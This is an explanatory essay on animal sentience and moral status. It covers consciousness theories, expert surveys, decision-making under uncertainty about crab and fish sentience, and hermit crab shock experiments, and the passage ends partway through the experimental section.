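# Sentience, Moral Status and the Uncertainty About Which Animals Are Conscious

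## Sentience, consciousness and moral status

Animal ethics is a young field of moral philosophy that deals with what humans owe to other animals. Half a century ago, as the American philosopher Shelly Kagan recalls in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, moral philosophers who mentioned animals at all mostly said only that cruelty to them is wrong. Many animal ethicists now hold that an animal matters morally because it is sentient, which means that it can have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. But nobody can observe another creature's experiences directly, and science has not settled which animals feel anything. Few people doubt that a dog feels pain when it yelps after someone treads on its paw, but there is more doubt about crabs and bees.

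Philosophers and scientists have responded differently to this uncertainty. The philosopher Michael Tye argues that behaviour can justify belief in an animal's consciousness even without a theory of what consciousness is. The biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins, who studies animal behaviour, sets the question of consciousness aside and measures welfare by other means. Two other philosophers, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, focus on how to act under uncertainty. Birch recommends precautions in proportion to the risk of suffering, and Sebo would weigh an animal's interests by the probability that it is sentient. Their disagreements are hard to follow without distinguishing a few concepts that everyday speech often treats as the same.

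### Consciousness and sentience

A creature is conscious, in the sense used here, if it has experiences. Philosophers call this "phenomenal consciousness" and often describe it with Thomas Nagel's (1974) phrase that there is "something it is like" to be that creature. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) illustrates the idea with a child chasing a ball thrown across a field. Physics can fully describe the ball's flight, because the flight feels like nothing to the ball. Physics can also describe the child's movements, but the child also hears and smells things, feels the ground underfoot, and may enjoy the chase. The child can have these experiences without reflecting on them or understanding that other people have experiences too.

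Much of what a brain does happens without any experience. Nobody feels the pituitary gland release a hormone, or the tiny changes of grip that keep a cup from slipping. Birch lists such cases to show that one can always wonder whether another animal has only unconscious processes like these.

The word "sentience" has two meanings, which Browning and Birch (2022) distinguish in *Animal sentience*. In the broad sense, it means consciousness. In the narrow sense, it means the capacity for experiences with a positive or negative "valence", which are experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, anxiety, boredom, warmth and joy. Animal ethicists and people who argue about animal welfare law usually have the narrow sense in mind, and that is the sense used from here on. Usage still varies, and Briffa (2026), commenting on Birch's book, finds unresolved conceptual problems in the subject.

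Every sentient creature is conscious, because a feeling has to be experienced, though consciousness may not require sentience. *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (Birch, 2017) points out that an animal could in principle experience the objects around it and the movements of its own body without finding any of this attractive or unpleasant.

DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, imagines a robot that is conscious but not sentient. It has built-in aims, perceives its surroundings and remembers what it has done, and there is something it is like to be this robot. But it cares about nothing and would not mind being destroyed. If it instead felt frustrated when it failed and satisfied when it succeeded, it would be sentient, even if it never felt pain.

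DeGrazia then asks whether bees might be like the indifferent robot. He suspects they are not, because a bee that cared about reaching food and staying alive would probably do better than one that was indifferent to both, and natural selection has had about 100 million years to favour bees that care. This reasoning is highly speculative, as he acknowledges. The robot example shows that the two concepts differ, but it is not evidence that any real animal has one capacity without the other.

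### Detecting damage and feeling pain

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli. When a person touches a hot pan, specialised nerve endings called nociceptors respond to the heat, and the hand pulls away automatically. Pain often accompanies nociception, but the International Association for the Study of Pain distinguishes the two. Its 2020 definition, reproduced in UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, describes pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind associated with actual or potential tissue damage. A note adds that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. The association also dropped older wording that relied on a person's ability to describe the experience, which matters for any creature that cannot talk.

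DeGrazia describes two components of human pain, which depend on largely distinct brain systems. One system registers where a harmful stimulus is and how intense it is, and the other registers the unpleasantness and motivates the person to act. Pain is a matter of sentience because it is unpleasant. He concludes that nociception, or something that works like it, is ordinarily necessary for pain but not sufficient.

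A paramecium, a single-celled organism, backs away from acid or a strong salt solution and swims off in another direction, or discharges defensive structures from its surface. Browning and Birch take this example from the philosopher Matthias Michel. Similar avoidance in a dog would look like a reaction to pain, but a paramecium has no nervous system, and hardly anyone thinks it suffers. Withdrawal from harm is therefore weak evidence of felt pain by itself, and researchers need other evidence as well.

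### The argument from sentience to moral status

To have moral status is to matter morally for one's own sake. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo compares a person with a painting. Needlessly destroying either may be wrong, but destroying the painting wrongs only the people who care about it, now or in the future, while harming a person wrongs that person even if nobody else minds. Things without moral status can still be valuable. A river may deserve strong legal protection because humans and animals depend on it. Sebo and Kagan also distinguish "standing", which is mattering at all, from "status", which is how much or in what way a being matters. Many other writers use "moral status" to mean mattering at all, and so does the rest of this discussion, except where it considers degrees of status.

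Sentientism is the view that sentience is what gives a being moral status. Its best-known early statement comes from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who complained in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that jurists had neglected the interests of animals and so left them "degraded into the class of things". In a footnote to the book's last chapter, he wrote that skin colour is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor, and that the number of a creature's legs or the hairiness of its skin is no better a reason. He also rejected reason and speech as criteria, arguing that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant. For Bentham, the question is not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but ..."

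The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made this thought central to the modern debate with *Animal Liberation* (1975). Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. A being that can have good or bad experiences has interests. At the least, it has an interest in avoiding the bad ones.
2. Interests deserve moral consideration for the sake of whoever has them, whatever species that is.
3. Some animals other than humans can have good or bad experiences.
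4. So those animals deserve moral consideration for their own sakes.

It is hard to deny that a creature whose life can feel better or worse to it has something at stake in how others treat it. Whether its species also matters is more contentious. Sebo argues against drawing the line around *Homo sapiens* because a species is an abstract category, often defined partly by shared genes, and it is unclear why a particular set of genes should decide whether someone matters. A line drawn at advanced reasoning would leave out many humans as well as most animals. This is reasoning by elimination, so a critic can still propose a feature that neither Bentham nor Sebo has ruled out. The claim that some animals are sentient is a factual one, and the question of which animals are sentient is known as the distribution question.

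Bentham did not think his argument forbade eating meat. He reasoned that animals have no prolonged dread of the future, and that a death at human hands can be quicker and less painful than a natural one. But he saw no reason why people should be free to torment them. One can dispute his view of killing and still accept the argument, because it concludes that sentient animals deserve consideration without settling what that consideration requires.

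The argument shows at most that sentience is sufficient for moral status. Showing that it is also necessary requires the further premise that only sentient beings have interests. Singer adds this premise, holding that a being must be capable of suffering and enjoyment to have interests at all. Joseph Moore, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, calls this the philosophically weakest part of Singer's argument and notes that the revised edition of *Animal Liberation* does nothing to strengthen it. DeGrazia offers some support with the example of an indifferent robot. He says that someone might admire the robot as one admires a rainbow but could not sympathise with it, because nothing that happens to it matters from its own point of view. This example relies on intuition and will not persuade a reader who thinks that a tree has an interest in water.

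Sebo's argument requires only that sentience be sufficient for moral status, and Kagan holds that agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals, is sufficient too. If sentience is also necessary, proof that an animal feels nothing would show that it has no moral status. Otherwise, the animal might still qualify on other grounds.

Some philosophers base moral status on something other than sentience. Rationalists hold that a being matters for its own sake only if it is capable of advanced language and reason, and so of having moral duties. Biocentrists extend moral status to every living thing, including plants, arguing that any organism has needs that can go unmet. Relational theorists base it on relationships between particular beings, such as the bond between parents and their children.

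### Do equal pains count equally?

People who agree that sentient animals matter still disagree about how much. Singer defends equal consideration of interests, the principle that similar interests should get equal weight no matter whose they are. This does not require identical treatment, and in *Angling for equality of consideration*, published by Times Higher Education, Singer rejects the idea that killing a mouse is as bad as killing a normal human being. Sebo illustrates the position with a case in which only one of two animals, an elephant or a mouse, can be saved. Singer could favour the elephant because it can suffer more, so saving it would prevent more suffering, but he would deny that the same amount of suffering matters more in an elephant than in a mouse.

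Kagan calls this view "unitarianism", since it recognises only one moral status, and he rejects it in favour of "hierarchy". His central argument is that the features that give beings moral standing come in degrees and that, unless something special prevents it, we should expect beings with more of those features to count for more. He concludes that people count for more than animals, and some animals for more than others.

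*How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan* (2019), Sebo's review of the book in which Kagan develops the view, describes one way to apply it, which is to multiply a being's well-being by its degree of status. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident would reduce an elephant's well-being by 10 units and a mouse's by 2. Singer would compare 10 with 2, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the elephant's status is 0.5 and the mouse's is 0.1, Kagan would compare 5 with 0.2, a ratio of 25 to 1. The two views differ most clearly when the stakes are equal. If each animal faces 4 units of pain, Singer has no reason to prefer either, while Kagan would still help the elephant.

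Sebo describes this as a kind of double counting, because the elephant's greater capacity to suffer raises both the amount of suffering and the weight of each unit. This objection is strongest when status depends on the capacity for well-being. Kagan also makes status depend on agency, and it is less obvious that agency has already been counted.

Kagan replies to unitarians that their view has implausible results when combined with a principle many people accept, that benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. A mouse's life presumably contains far less well-being than almost any human life, so if mice and people have equal status, this principle would repeatedly favour mice over people. Hierarchy also has an awkward result, because humans with severe cognitive impairments may end up with a lower status than other humans. Kagan softens this by giving some weight to the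 fact that they could have been persons, by which he means beings with advanced agency, but he concedes that most people will find the result hard to accept.

Sebo distrusts the intuitions behind such verdicts. People tend to underestimate what animals can feel and do, and they have a motive to rank animals low, because a higher ranking would oblige them to change nearly everything about how they live. Ranking animals higher to compensate would not help much, since people would rely on similarly biased intuitions to decide how large the correction should be. This weakens Kagan's evidence but does not establish unitarianism. For that, Sebo relies on the principle of equal consideration, which Kagan's cases challenge. In a co-written review essay, Willem van der Deijl instead rejects Kagan's premises that agency is the ultimate ground of moral standing and that unitarianism demands too much.

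The parties to this dispute agree about present practice. Kagan calls the way people treat animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and worries that readers will wrongly take hierarchy to excuse it.

### Criterion and decision procedure

Shopkeepers are not supposed to sell wine to people too immature to handle it, but they can't assess each customer's maturity, so they check dates of birth. This turns away some mature seventeen-year-olds and lets some foolish adults buy wine. Philosophers would call maturity the criterion, which determines whether a sale is acceptable, and the age check a decision procedure, the rule people follow when they have to act. A good decision procedure may not mention the criterion at all, but it has to give tolerable results when used by people with limited time and knowledge.

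On Kagan's view, an animal's degree of status depends on its own capacities, but he expects that the best rules for actual people would sort animals into perhaps half a dozen levels, mostly by species or larger biological groups. Nobody can investigate the psychology of each animal they meet, and he thinks that people who tried would usually rate animals too low. The rules would allow for obvious exceptions. In his example, a golden retriever that a miraculous vitamin has turned into a poet should have the same status as any other person.

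Sentientism is a claim about the criterion for moral status. If it is true, a snail that can suffer matters even if nobody ever finds out that it can. The instruction "consider the interests of every sentient animal" is a decision procedure, and it works poorly for somebody who cannot tell whether snails are sentient. A sentientist can accept that this procedure fails, keep the criterion and look for a better rule.

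## Why it is hard to tell which animals are conscious, and what that does to ethics

Anyone who wants to consider the interests of every sentient animal has to find out which animals are sentient, and observing them more closely may not be enough. A naturalist can describe in detail how a snail pulls in its tentacles when touched, but nobody has an agreed way to infer from that description whether the snail felt anything.

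### Other people and other species

A version of this difficulty arises with human beings. Each of us can observe only our own mind directly, and the question of how we know about anyone else's is called the problem of other minds. In a dialogue with an imagined critic, written in 2024 for the London School of Economics, Birch answers that we use inference to the best explanation. Other people talk about how they feel, and what they say fits what they do. It is simpler to suppose that they have experiences much like our own than that they are all faking, or that they use words like "tired" and "excited" for internal processes that feel like nothing. Either alternative requires a vast difference between oneself and everybody else, with no evidence for it and no account of how it arose.

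Birch thinks the same reasoning covers children who cannot yet talk, and a dog chasing a ball. There is less evidence to reason from when an animal is further from humans. A crab does not speak, people cannot read its face, and its lineage split from ours more than half a billion years ago. *Animal Consciousness*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Birch co-wrote, points out that nobody proposes doubt about other humans' consciousness as a serious basis for policy. People who doubt that bees have experiences, however, are sincere.

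The same entry separates the distribution question from the "phenomenological question" of what an animal's experiences are like. Nagel assumed that bats have experiences and argued that science could not tell us what those experiences are like. People disagree about whether crabs have experiences at all, and four obstacles make that disagreement hard to settle.

### Experience is private

Researchers can record an animal's behavior and neural activity, but not what it feels, if it feels anything. Scientists use observable effects to infer many things they cannot observe directly. Some have concluded that animal consciousness lies outside science altogether, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that this conclusion also requires assuming that consciousness helps to explain nothing creatures do apart from talking. If pain helps to explain why an animal guards an injured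 limb, then the guarding is some evidence of pain.

Birch gives his imagined critic a more careful objection:

1. A scientific explanation may cite only causes that researchers have independent reason to believe in, and independent reason to think capable of producing the effect. Darwin, for example, studied selective breeding closely before he used natural selection to explain the diversity of life.
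2. The only independent reason to think that experiences exist and affect behaviour comes from people's first-person knowledge of their own minds.
3. Scientific psychology does not admit first-person evidence.
4. So scientists may not cite experiences to explain what animals do.

The critic adds that the brain might produce experience without being affected by it, a view philosophers call epiphenomenalism. If this view is true, no animal ever does anything because of how it feels.

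Birch rejects the third step. He says he knows that he went back to the Musée d'Orsay because he had enjoyed an earlier visit, and he thinks scientists should treat such knowledge as fallible evidence instead of banning it. But people are often wrong about why they did something, so a memory like this is weak support for a general claim about what experience does. The psychologist William James made a stronger argument in 1890. If feelings had no effects, he argued, natural selection could not have matched them to what harms or helps the body, and burning might as easily have felt pleasant as painful. This is some reason to think that feelings influence behaviour, though it does not show which behaviours require them.

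### The same behaviour can happen without awareness

People with damage to the visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Some of them have blindsight, which means they can still guess what is in the "blind" area, avoid obstacles there, and learn to react to threats they say they cannot see. In *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* (The Transmitter, 2024), the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau uses blindsight to argue that flexible behaviour can occur without subjective experience.

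Emotional reactions can also bypass awareness. In an experiment reported in 2005, Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger flashed happy or angry faces on a screen for about a sixtieth of a second, then covered each with a neutral face so that participants did not notice the expression. The participants then poured themselves a fruit drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but their ratings of their own mood did not change. Their brains had apparently registered the faces as good or bad, and this changed what they did without producing a feeling they could report.

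The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux similarly argues that much of what we call a fear response, in humans and other mammals, comes from a "defensive survival circuit" that is separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience. A rat that freezes at a sound might therefore be afraid, or the circuit might be making it freeze without any feeling of fear.

These findings make it risky to infer a feeling from a single behaviour, but they have limits. The people with blindsight and the thirsty participants were conscious and lacked awareness only of particular stimuli, so the findings do not show that a creature with no experiences could feed, fight, learn and choose throughout its life. Mood ratings may also miss slight or brief feelings. Lau would reply that decapitated insects and even plants show some signs of learning, so at least simple forms of learning do not require experience. An indicator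 should carry much weight only if it is something humans cannot do, or do much worse, when they are unaware of the stimulus.

### Theories of consciousness disagree

A well-supported theory of consciousness would help, because researchers could then check whether a crab's nervous system meets the theory's conditions. There are many theories, but none is generally accepted. In *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022) questioned 166 consciousness researchers who had attended the field's annual conference. Asked whether consciousness requires "higher-order" states, meaning mental states about one's own mental states, 34.5 per cent answered yes. Francken and colleagues found no consensus on this question, which would have required more than 75 per cent of respondents to lean the same way.

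Higher-order theorists hold that a perception is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as having it. On this view, a creature that responds to something red consciously experiences red only if it also registers in some way that it is seeing red. If registering this requires something like a thought, few animals are conscious, which critics treat as a reason to reject the theory. Some higher-order theorists require less, such as a mechanism that monitors how reliable the brain's own sensory signals are. LeDoux, who favours a higher-order theory, thinks only humans have the most advanced, self-knowing form of consciousness but finds a simpler form plausible in other mammals.

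Global workspace theorists hold that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that systems for memory, reasoning and action can use it. In animals, they look for working memory, attention, and the combining of information from different senses. The human brain does much of its broadcasting through the layered cortex, which birds and fish lack, so applying the theory to them depends on whether a different structure could do the same job and count.

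The neuroscientist Björn Merker instead traces consciousness to the midbrain, an evolutionarily ancient region beneath the cortex. It combines information about the body's needs, its position and its surroundings, and helps select the next action. Every vertebrate has a midbrain. Insects lack one, but in 2016 Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that structures in the insect brain do a similar job.

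According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a quantity that measures roughly how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. This quantity depends only on the system's physical structure, so behaviour is at best indirect evidence of consciousness. Nobody can calculate the quantity for a whole brain, but a highly interconnected nervous system should have some of it.

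Applied to a bird, a fish and an insect, the theories give roughly these verdicts:

| Theory | Bird | Fish | Insect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order, if it requires thoughts about one's own states | Doubtful | Probably not conscious | Almost certainly not conscious |
| Global workspace | Probably conscious, if a bird's brain structures can do the cortex's job | Open | Open |
| Midbrain | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious, if Barron and Klein are right |
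| Integrated information | Conscious to some degree | Conscious to some degree | Conscious to some degree |

Some proposals split the animals differently again. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey links consciousness to warm-bloodedness, which would include birds and exclude fish.

Researchers cannot easily avoid this disagreement by ignoring theories and listing signs of consciousness, because their theories influence which signs they look for. A global workspace theorist would see good working memory in a fish as significant evidence of consciousness, while an integrated information theorist would consider it nearly irrelevant.

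### Nothing to check an indicator against

Doctors can check a new blood test for a disease by trying it on patients whose diagnosis a biopsy has confirmed and on healthy people, which shows how often the test misses the disease and how often it gives a false alarm. For consciousness, the closest equivalent to a biopsy is a person's own report, which LeDoux has called the gold standard, and no animal can give one. Muehlhauser (2017) reviewed evidence from neuroscience, animal behaviour and philosophy in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* and concluded that, apart from human self-report, researchers barely know which kinds of evidence are relevant.

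Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.5 probability that crabs are sentient. She then learns that crabs show an indicator found in 90 per cent of sentient species. How far she should revise her estimate depends on how common the indicator is among non-sentient species. If 10 per cent of them show it, her estimate should rise to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. If 80 per cent do, it should rise only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. These percentages are invented, and nobody can supply the real ones, because there is no agreed list of non-sentient species to check.

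Some philosophers hope that consciousness science can start with fallible signs of consciousness and refine them, as early chemists did with gold. Chemists identified gold by its colour and softness long before anyone knew about atomic structure. But people broadly agreed about which metal looked like gold, while consciousness researchers disagree even about the initial signs.

Researchers usually identify what humans can do only with awareness, then look for the same abilities in animals. They can partly check the first step, since people can report whether they were aware of a stimulus. Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, mentions two weaknesses of this approach. It favours human-like consciousness, so it could miss a creature whose experience depends on a different kind of brain. Researchers may also raise their confidence that an animal is conscious more when they find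 an indicator than they lower it when they don't. The first bias leads to underestimating consciousness and the second to overestimating it, and it is hard to tell which is larger for any given species.

### What philosophers and scientists believe

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 1,092 professional philosophers answered a 2020 survey question about which groups have at least some conscious members.

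| Group | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95% | 0.2% |
| Cats | 89% | 4% |
| Newborn babies | 84% | 5% |
| Fish | 65% | 15% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% |
| Worms | 24% | 47% |
| Plants | 7% | 80% |

The philosophers were almost evenly split over whether flies are conscious, and more than a quarter took neither side. The survey had no question about crabs or any other crustacean.

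Specialists in animal behaviour are also divided about invertebrates. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, surveyed 100 researchers, of whom 92 per cent thought that most or nearly all non-human primates are conscious. The figure was 73 per cent for other mammals, 64 per cent for octopuses and their relatives, and 61 per cent for birds. Fifty-one per cent thought that at least some insects are conscious. The survey defined consciousness as awareness of one's own existence, which requires more than having experiences, so these figures may understate how many respondents think these animals are conscious in the sense used here. The respondents volunteered and 45 per cent were graduate students, so they may not represent the whole field.

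Zipple and colleagues also asked respondents how confident they were. Average confidence was lowest for the animal groups that respondents thought least likely to be conscious, and the researchers concluded that when people are unsure whether an animal is conscious, they assume it is not. The pattern fits that conclusion, but it is a correlation between group averages, and it could also arise because people feel surer about animals that resemble them.

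Yakhlef, Magalhães-Sant'Ana and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness*, asked 87 people who work in wildlife conservation to rate species from 1 (no consciousness) to 7 (consciousness comparable to a human's). Chimpanzees averaged 6.6, ravens 5.7, octopuses 5.5, honeybees 3.3 and salmon 3.2. A rating of 3 is hard to interpret because it could come from someone who doubts that salmon feel anything, or from someone who is sure they do but thinks their experience is much simpler than ours.

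The best-known statement of expert opinion is the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of April 2024. Its signatories claim "strong scientific support" for consciousness in other mammals and in birds, and at least "a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. They conclude that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility when making decisions that affect the animal. Around 40 people signed on the first day, and more than 500 scientists and philosophers had signed within weeks. The philosopher Kristin Andrews, one of the organisers, explains in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that a review paper would have represented only its authors' views, while a declaration could show broad agreement on a fairly conservative position.

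A list of signatures cannot show how many experts disagree, since people who disagree don't sign. Lau questions the claim of "wide agreement" because well-known sceptics such as LeDoux doubt the case for consciousness even in rodents. He also objects that the organisers used flexible behaviour, in the form of learning, memory and problem-solving, to support a claim about subjective experience. Birch told him that the two are conceptually distinct but might turn out to be the same thing in practice, or closely related. Lau fears that premature declarations will damage the field's reputation and slow the search for better tests.

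His criticism is mainly of the phrase "strong scientific support". He would like to believe that birds and other mammals are probably conscious, and nothing in his argument rules out a realistic possibility that fish or crabs are conscious. The signatories base their ethical conclusion on that weaker claim. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) are similarly cautious in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*. They review evidence on emotion, attention and sleep in insects, and accept that there can be no formal certainty about whether insects are conscious.

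### The problem for ethics

The uncertainty causes trouble for sentientism through a short argument:

1. If an animal is sentient, people ought to take its suffering into account for its own sake.
2. For many animals, nobody can at present establish whether they are sentient, and research is unlikely to settle the matter soon.
3. People's choices affect these animals now, so they cannot wait for an answer.
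4. An instruction to consider every sentient animal does not tell people what to do about an animal whose sentience they cannot establish.
5. So sentientism, without some further rule, does not tell people how to treat many of the animals they affect.

The second premise is the most open to dispute, because it depends on how much certainty one demands. If near-certainty is necessary, the premise holds for crabs and perhaps even for birds. If reasonable belief is enough, good evidence might justify it. The conclusion identifies only a gap in the guidance that sentientism gives, and does not imply that the animals lack moral status.

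This uncertainty matters partly because it affects so many animals. Birch cites an estimate of one to three trillion wild fish caught each year. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke calculated in 2024 that the annual catch averaged between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion fish from 2000 to 2019. Many of these fish suffocate or die of their injuries after fishers land them. If fish feel pain, the total suffering could be vast, even if each fish suffers much less than a human would.

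The question "Is this animal sentient?" also involves more than one uncertainty. A crab might have no experiences, or it might have experiences, such as seeing light and dark, that never feel good or bad. Or it might feel pain, but only faintly. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that crabs are conscious and thinks that, if they are, there is an even chance that their experiences can feel good or bad. Her credence that crabs are sentient should then be 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The intensity of a crab's feelings affects how much is at stake if crabs are sentient, not how likely it is that they are. Sebo separates probability from intensity with a hypothetical ant that has a 10 per cent chance of being conscious and could, if conscious, suffer 10 per cent as much as a human. Better evidence might raise one of these figures and lower the other.

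Anyone deciding how to treat an animal can make a false positive, treating it as sentient when it feels nothing, or a false negative, treating it as unfeeling when it can suffer. Sebo argues that with animals the false negative is often far worse, since it can allow suffering on a huge scale for trivial reasons, while the false positive mostly wastes concern and resources. But this depends on the case. If health workers in a region with malaria stopped killing mosquitoes because they might feel pain, and mosquitoes feel nothing, people would die for no benefit. Lau points to a smaller harm, that statements about fish sentience have reportedly made research harder to fund.

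Scientists have traditionally worried more about accepting a false claim than about missing a true one. Birch thinks this is the wrong attitude when deciding how to treat animals, because persistently refusing to recognise real suffering also does harm. One can agree with him about how to treat animals and still keep strict standards for scientific belief. A biologist may reasonably decline to assert that crabs feel pain while supporting a law that protects them in case they do.

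### Whether an undetectable property can decide who matters

Some writers conclude from this that sentience is the wrong criterion of moral status. They argue that a criterion has to be something people can detect, and that for many kinds of beings, nobody can reliably detect sentience, so people should use something more observable. Dung (2022), in *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status is Flawed*, calls this the epistemic (knowledge-based) objection and finds versions of it in several authors. Henry Shevlin proposes to judge a being's moral status by how far it shares psychological capacities with beings whose moral status we already accept, and John Danaher by whether it behaves roughly as they do. David Gunkel, who writes about robots, bases moral status on our relationships with a being. Dung also sees the objection as implicit in Dawkins's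 view that welfare science should proceed independently of questions about consciousness.

Dung's reply depends on the distinction between criterion and decision procedure, though he uses other words for it. His "ground" is what this discussion calls the criterion, and his "criterion" is a practical test that belongs to the decision procedure. The text below keeps this discussion's terms.

He first considers whether the difficulty of detecting sentience could show that sentientism is false, and he thinks it could not. Having the chemical structure H2O is what makes something water, and this would still be so if people could not test most of the liquids they came across. Philosophers can assess sentientism without being able to detect consciousness in a crab, because they do it by imagining two nearly identical cases, one with consciousness and one without, and asking whether the difference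 matters morally.

Dung then supposes that sentientism is true and that someone proposes an observable feature, F, as the practical test of moral status. If F reliably accompanies sentience, it is an indicator of sentience, so people can detect sentience after all. If it does not, F fails to pick out the beings that matter, so it is not a test of moral status. Either way, the difficulty of detecting sentience gives no one a reason to look for something else instead. If nothing indicated sentience, Dung writes, the rational response would be to despair.

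The reply about the criterion is persuasive. If a crab is in agony, it is hard to believe that its agony doesn't matter just because no instrument can detect it. Someone could still object that moral principles are rules for people to live by, so a principle nobody can apply is not a genuine one. Dung assumes the opposite, and his water analogy will not persuade anyone who thinks morality differs from chemistry in this respect.

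The argument about F is looser, because reliability comes in degrees and a rule can be worth following even if it is inaccurate. The age check for buying wine is a crude guide to maturity, yet shopkeepers are right to use it. A rule that protects every animal with nociceptors would probably include some animals that feel nothing, but it could still be sensible if protection requires little sacrifice. Dung can accept this, since the purpose of such a rule is still to avoid harming sentient animals. His argument is compatible with using an imperfect rule, provided people judge it by how well it serves beings that can feel.

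He does not think we need to despair in practice. He argues that we are completely ignorant about few beings, and that it would be a mistake to assign a 50 per cent credence to the sentience of every being. We have better reason to attribute sentience to some than to others, and there are principles for acting on beliefs that fall short of knowledge.

### The crab case

To compare these principles, suppose a seafood processor is about to boil 10,000 crabs alive. Stunning them first would cost 1 unit per crab in equipment, labour and lost time. If crabs are sentient, stunning would spare each of them 5 units of harm.

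The example assumes that the costs and the harms fit on a single scale, so that a unit of one matters as much as a unit of the other. Real cases are rarely so neat, and a figure such as 5 already includes a guess about how intense a crab's pain would be. The crabs die either way, which leaves out the question of whether killing them is wrong and isolates the question of suffering. The total losses are:

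| | If crabs are sentient | If crabs feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Stun them first | 10,000 units of cost | 10,000 units of cost |
| Boil them without stunning | 50,000 units of harm | No loss |

Deciding whether to stun crabs is hard for a processor who doesn't know whether they are sentient. Stunning is clearly the better choice if they are, and a waste if they feel nothing.

### Four ways of handling the uncertainty

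Shriver (2020), in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, classifies approaches to such choices as precise, precautionary or probabilistic. A precise account aims to specify which animals are sentient, so that people can treat each species accordingly. In the crab case, the processor would rely on the best available verdict about crustaceans. Tye's approach is closest to this, because he tries to justify a belief about crabs from how they behave. Shriver thinks that precise accounts can provide guidance but are not directly relevant to decisions or policy. One difficulty is that a verdict of "sentient" or "not sentient" leaves out how likely it is to be wrong, which the processor might want to know before spending 10,000 units.

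Under a precautionary approach, people protect an animal once the evidence of its sentience passes some threshold short of proof. For example, regulators might require that crabs be stunned because they could well be sentient. Shriver recommends this approach for giving animals basic protections. Its results depend heavily on where the threshold lies and how much people should give up for the sake of caution, and Birch's version addresses both.

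Probabilistic approaches, such as Sebo's, give an animal's possible suffering more weight the more confident we are that the animal is sentient. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that crabs are sentient would give their possible suffering some weight, but less than if she were sure. Shriver considers this approach more relevant to decisions in which people must carefully weigh good and bad consequences. However, it requires a number, and the disagreements described above make any particular number hard to defend.

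Dung would combine these approaches by using precaution to decide which animals the law and our moral deliberation should cover, and then weighing each animal's interests in proportion to the probability that it is sentient.

Bracketing, which is not among Shriver's three, sets aside the question of consciousness. Dawkins takes this approach, assessing welfare by asking whether animals are healthy and have what they want, because researchers can study both without deciding whether the animal feels anything. In the crab case, they might investigate whether boiling injures a crab before it dies and whether crabs will go to some trouble to avoid hot water. If both are true, the processor still has to decide whether the wants of a creature that may feel nothing are worth 10,000 units.

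## What experiments on fish, crabs and bees have shown

An animal can withdraw from harm by reflex alone, so biologists testing whether crabs, fish or bees feel pain look for behaviour that a reflex could not produce. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, explains the reasoning behind his and his colleagues' experiments on crabs at Queen's University Belfast. A reflex gets the animal away from the harm but has little or no lasting effect. Pain requires extra nerve circuits, which use up resources, so it probably would not have evolved unless it did more, such as keeping the animal away from the place where it was hurt.

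In a motivational trade-off, an animal puts up with more harm when it stands to gain or keep something better. Its nervous system has to combine the damage signal with information about the reward. An animal that learns to avoid a place has to connect the damage with the place and remember the connection. If injured animals seek out a painkiller while healthy ones ignore it, the injured ones must somehow register that the drug improves their condition. A simple reflex depends only on the stimulus, so all three behaviours are better evidence of pain than flinching is.

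### Crabs that weigh a shock against a shell

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells, which protect them from predators, and they rarely leave one unless another is available. In 2009, Appel and Elwood housed crabs in either periwinkle shells or top shells, which the crabs like less. They gave the crabs electric shocks to the abdomen through the shells, starting at a low voltage and increasing it every two seconds. The type of shell did not affect the voltage at which crabs first flinched, so the flinch looks like a reflex. But crabs left top shells at 15.0 volts on average and periwinkle shells at 17.7 volts, which suggests that leaving was not a reflex, since the quality of the shell should not affect a reflex.

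In a companion experiment in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave crabs ten weak shocks of equal strength. Most stayed in their shells, but more left top shells than periwinkle shells. Twenty seconds after the last shock, Elwood and Appel offered a new shell to the crabs that had stayed. Shocked crabs approached it sooner than unshocked ones, spent less time inspecting it and were more likely to move in. In a later experiment, crabs still treated a new shell differently a day after being shocked.

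Crabs could behave this way without feeling anything. Suppose shocks strengthen one signal in the crab's nervous system, a good shell strengthens another, and the crab leaves when the shock signal is stronger. It would then stay longer in a better shell whether or not the shocks hurt. The shocks might also lower the value that the same mechanism gives to the shell, and that change could last a day without any feeling.

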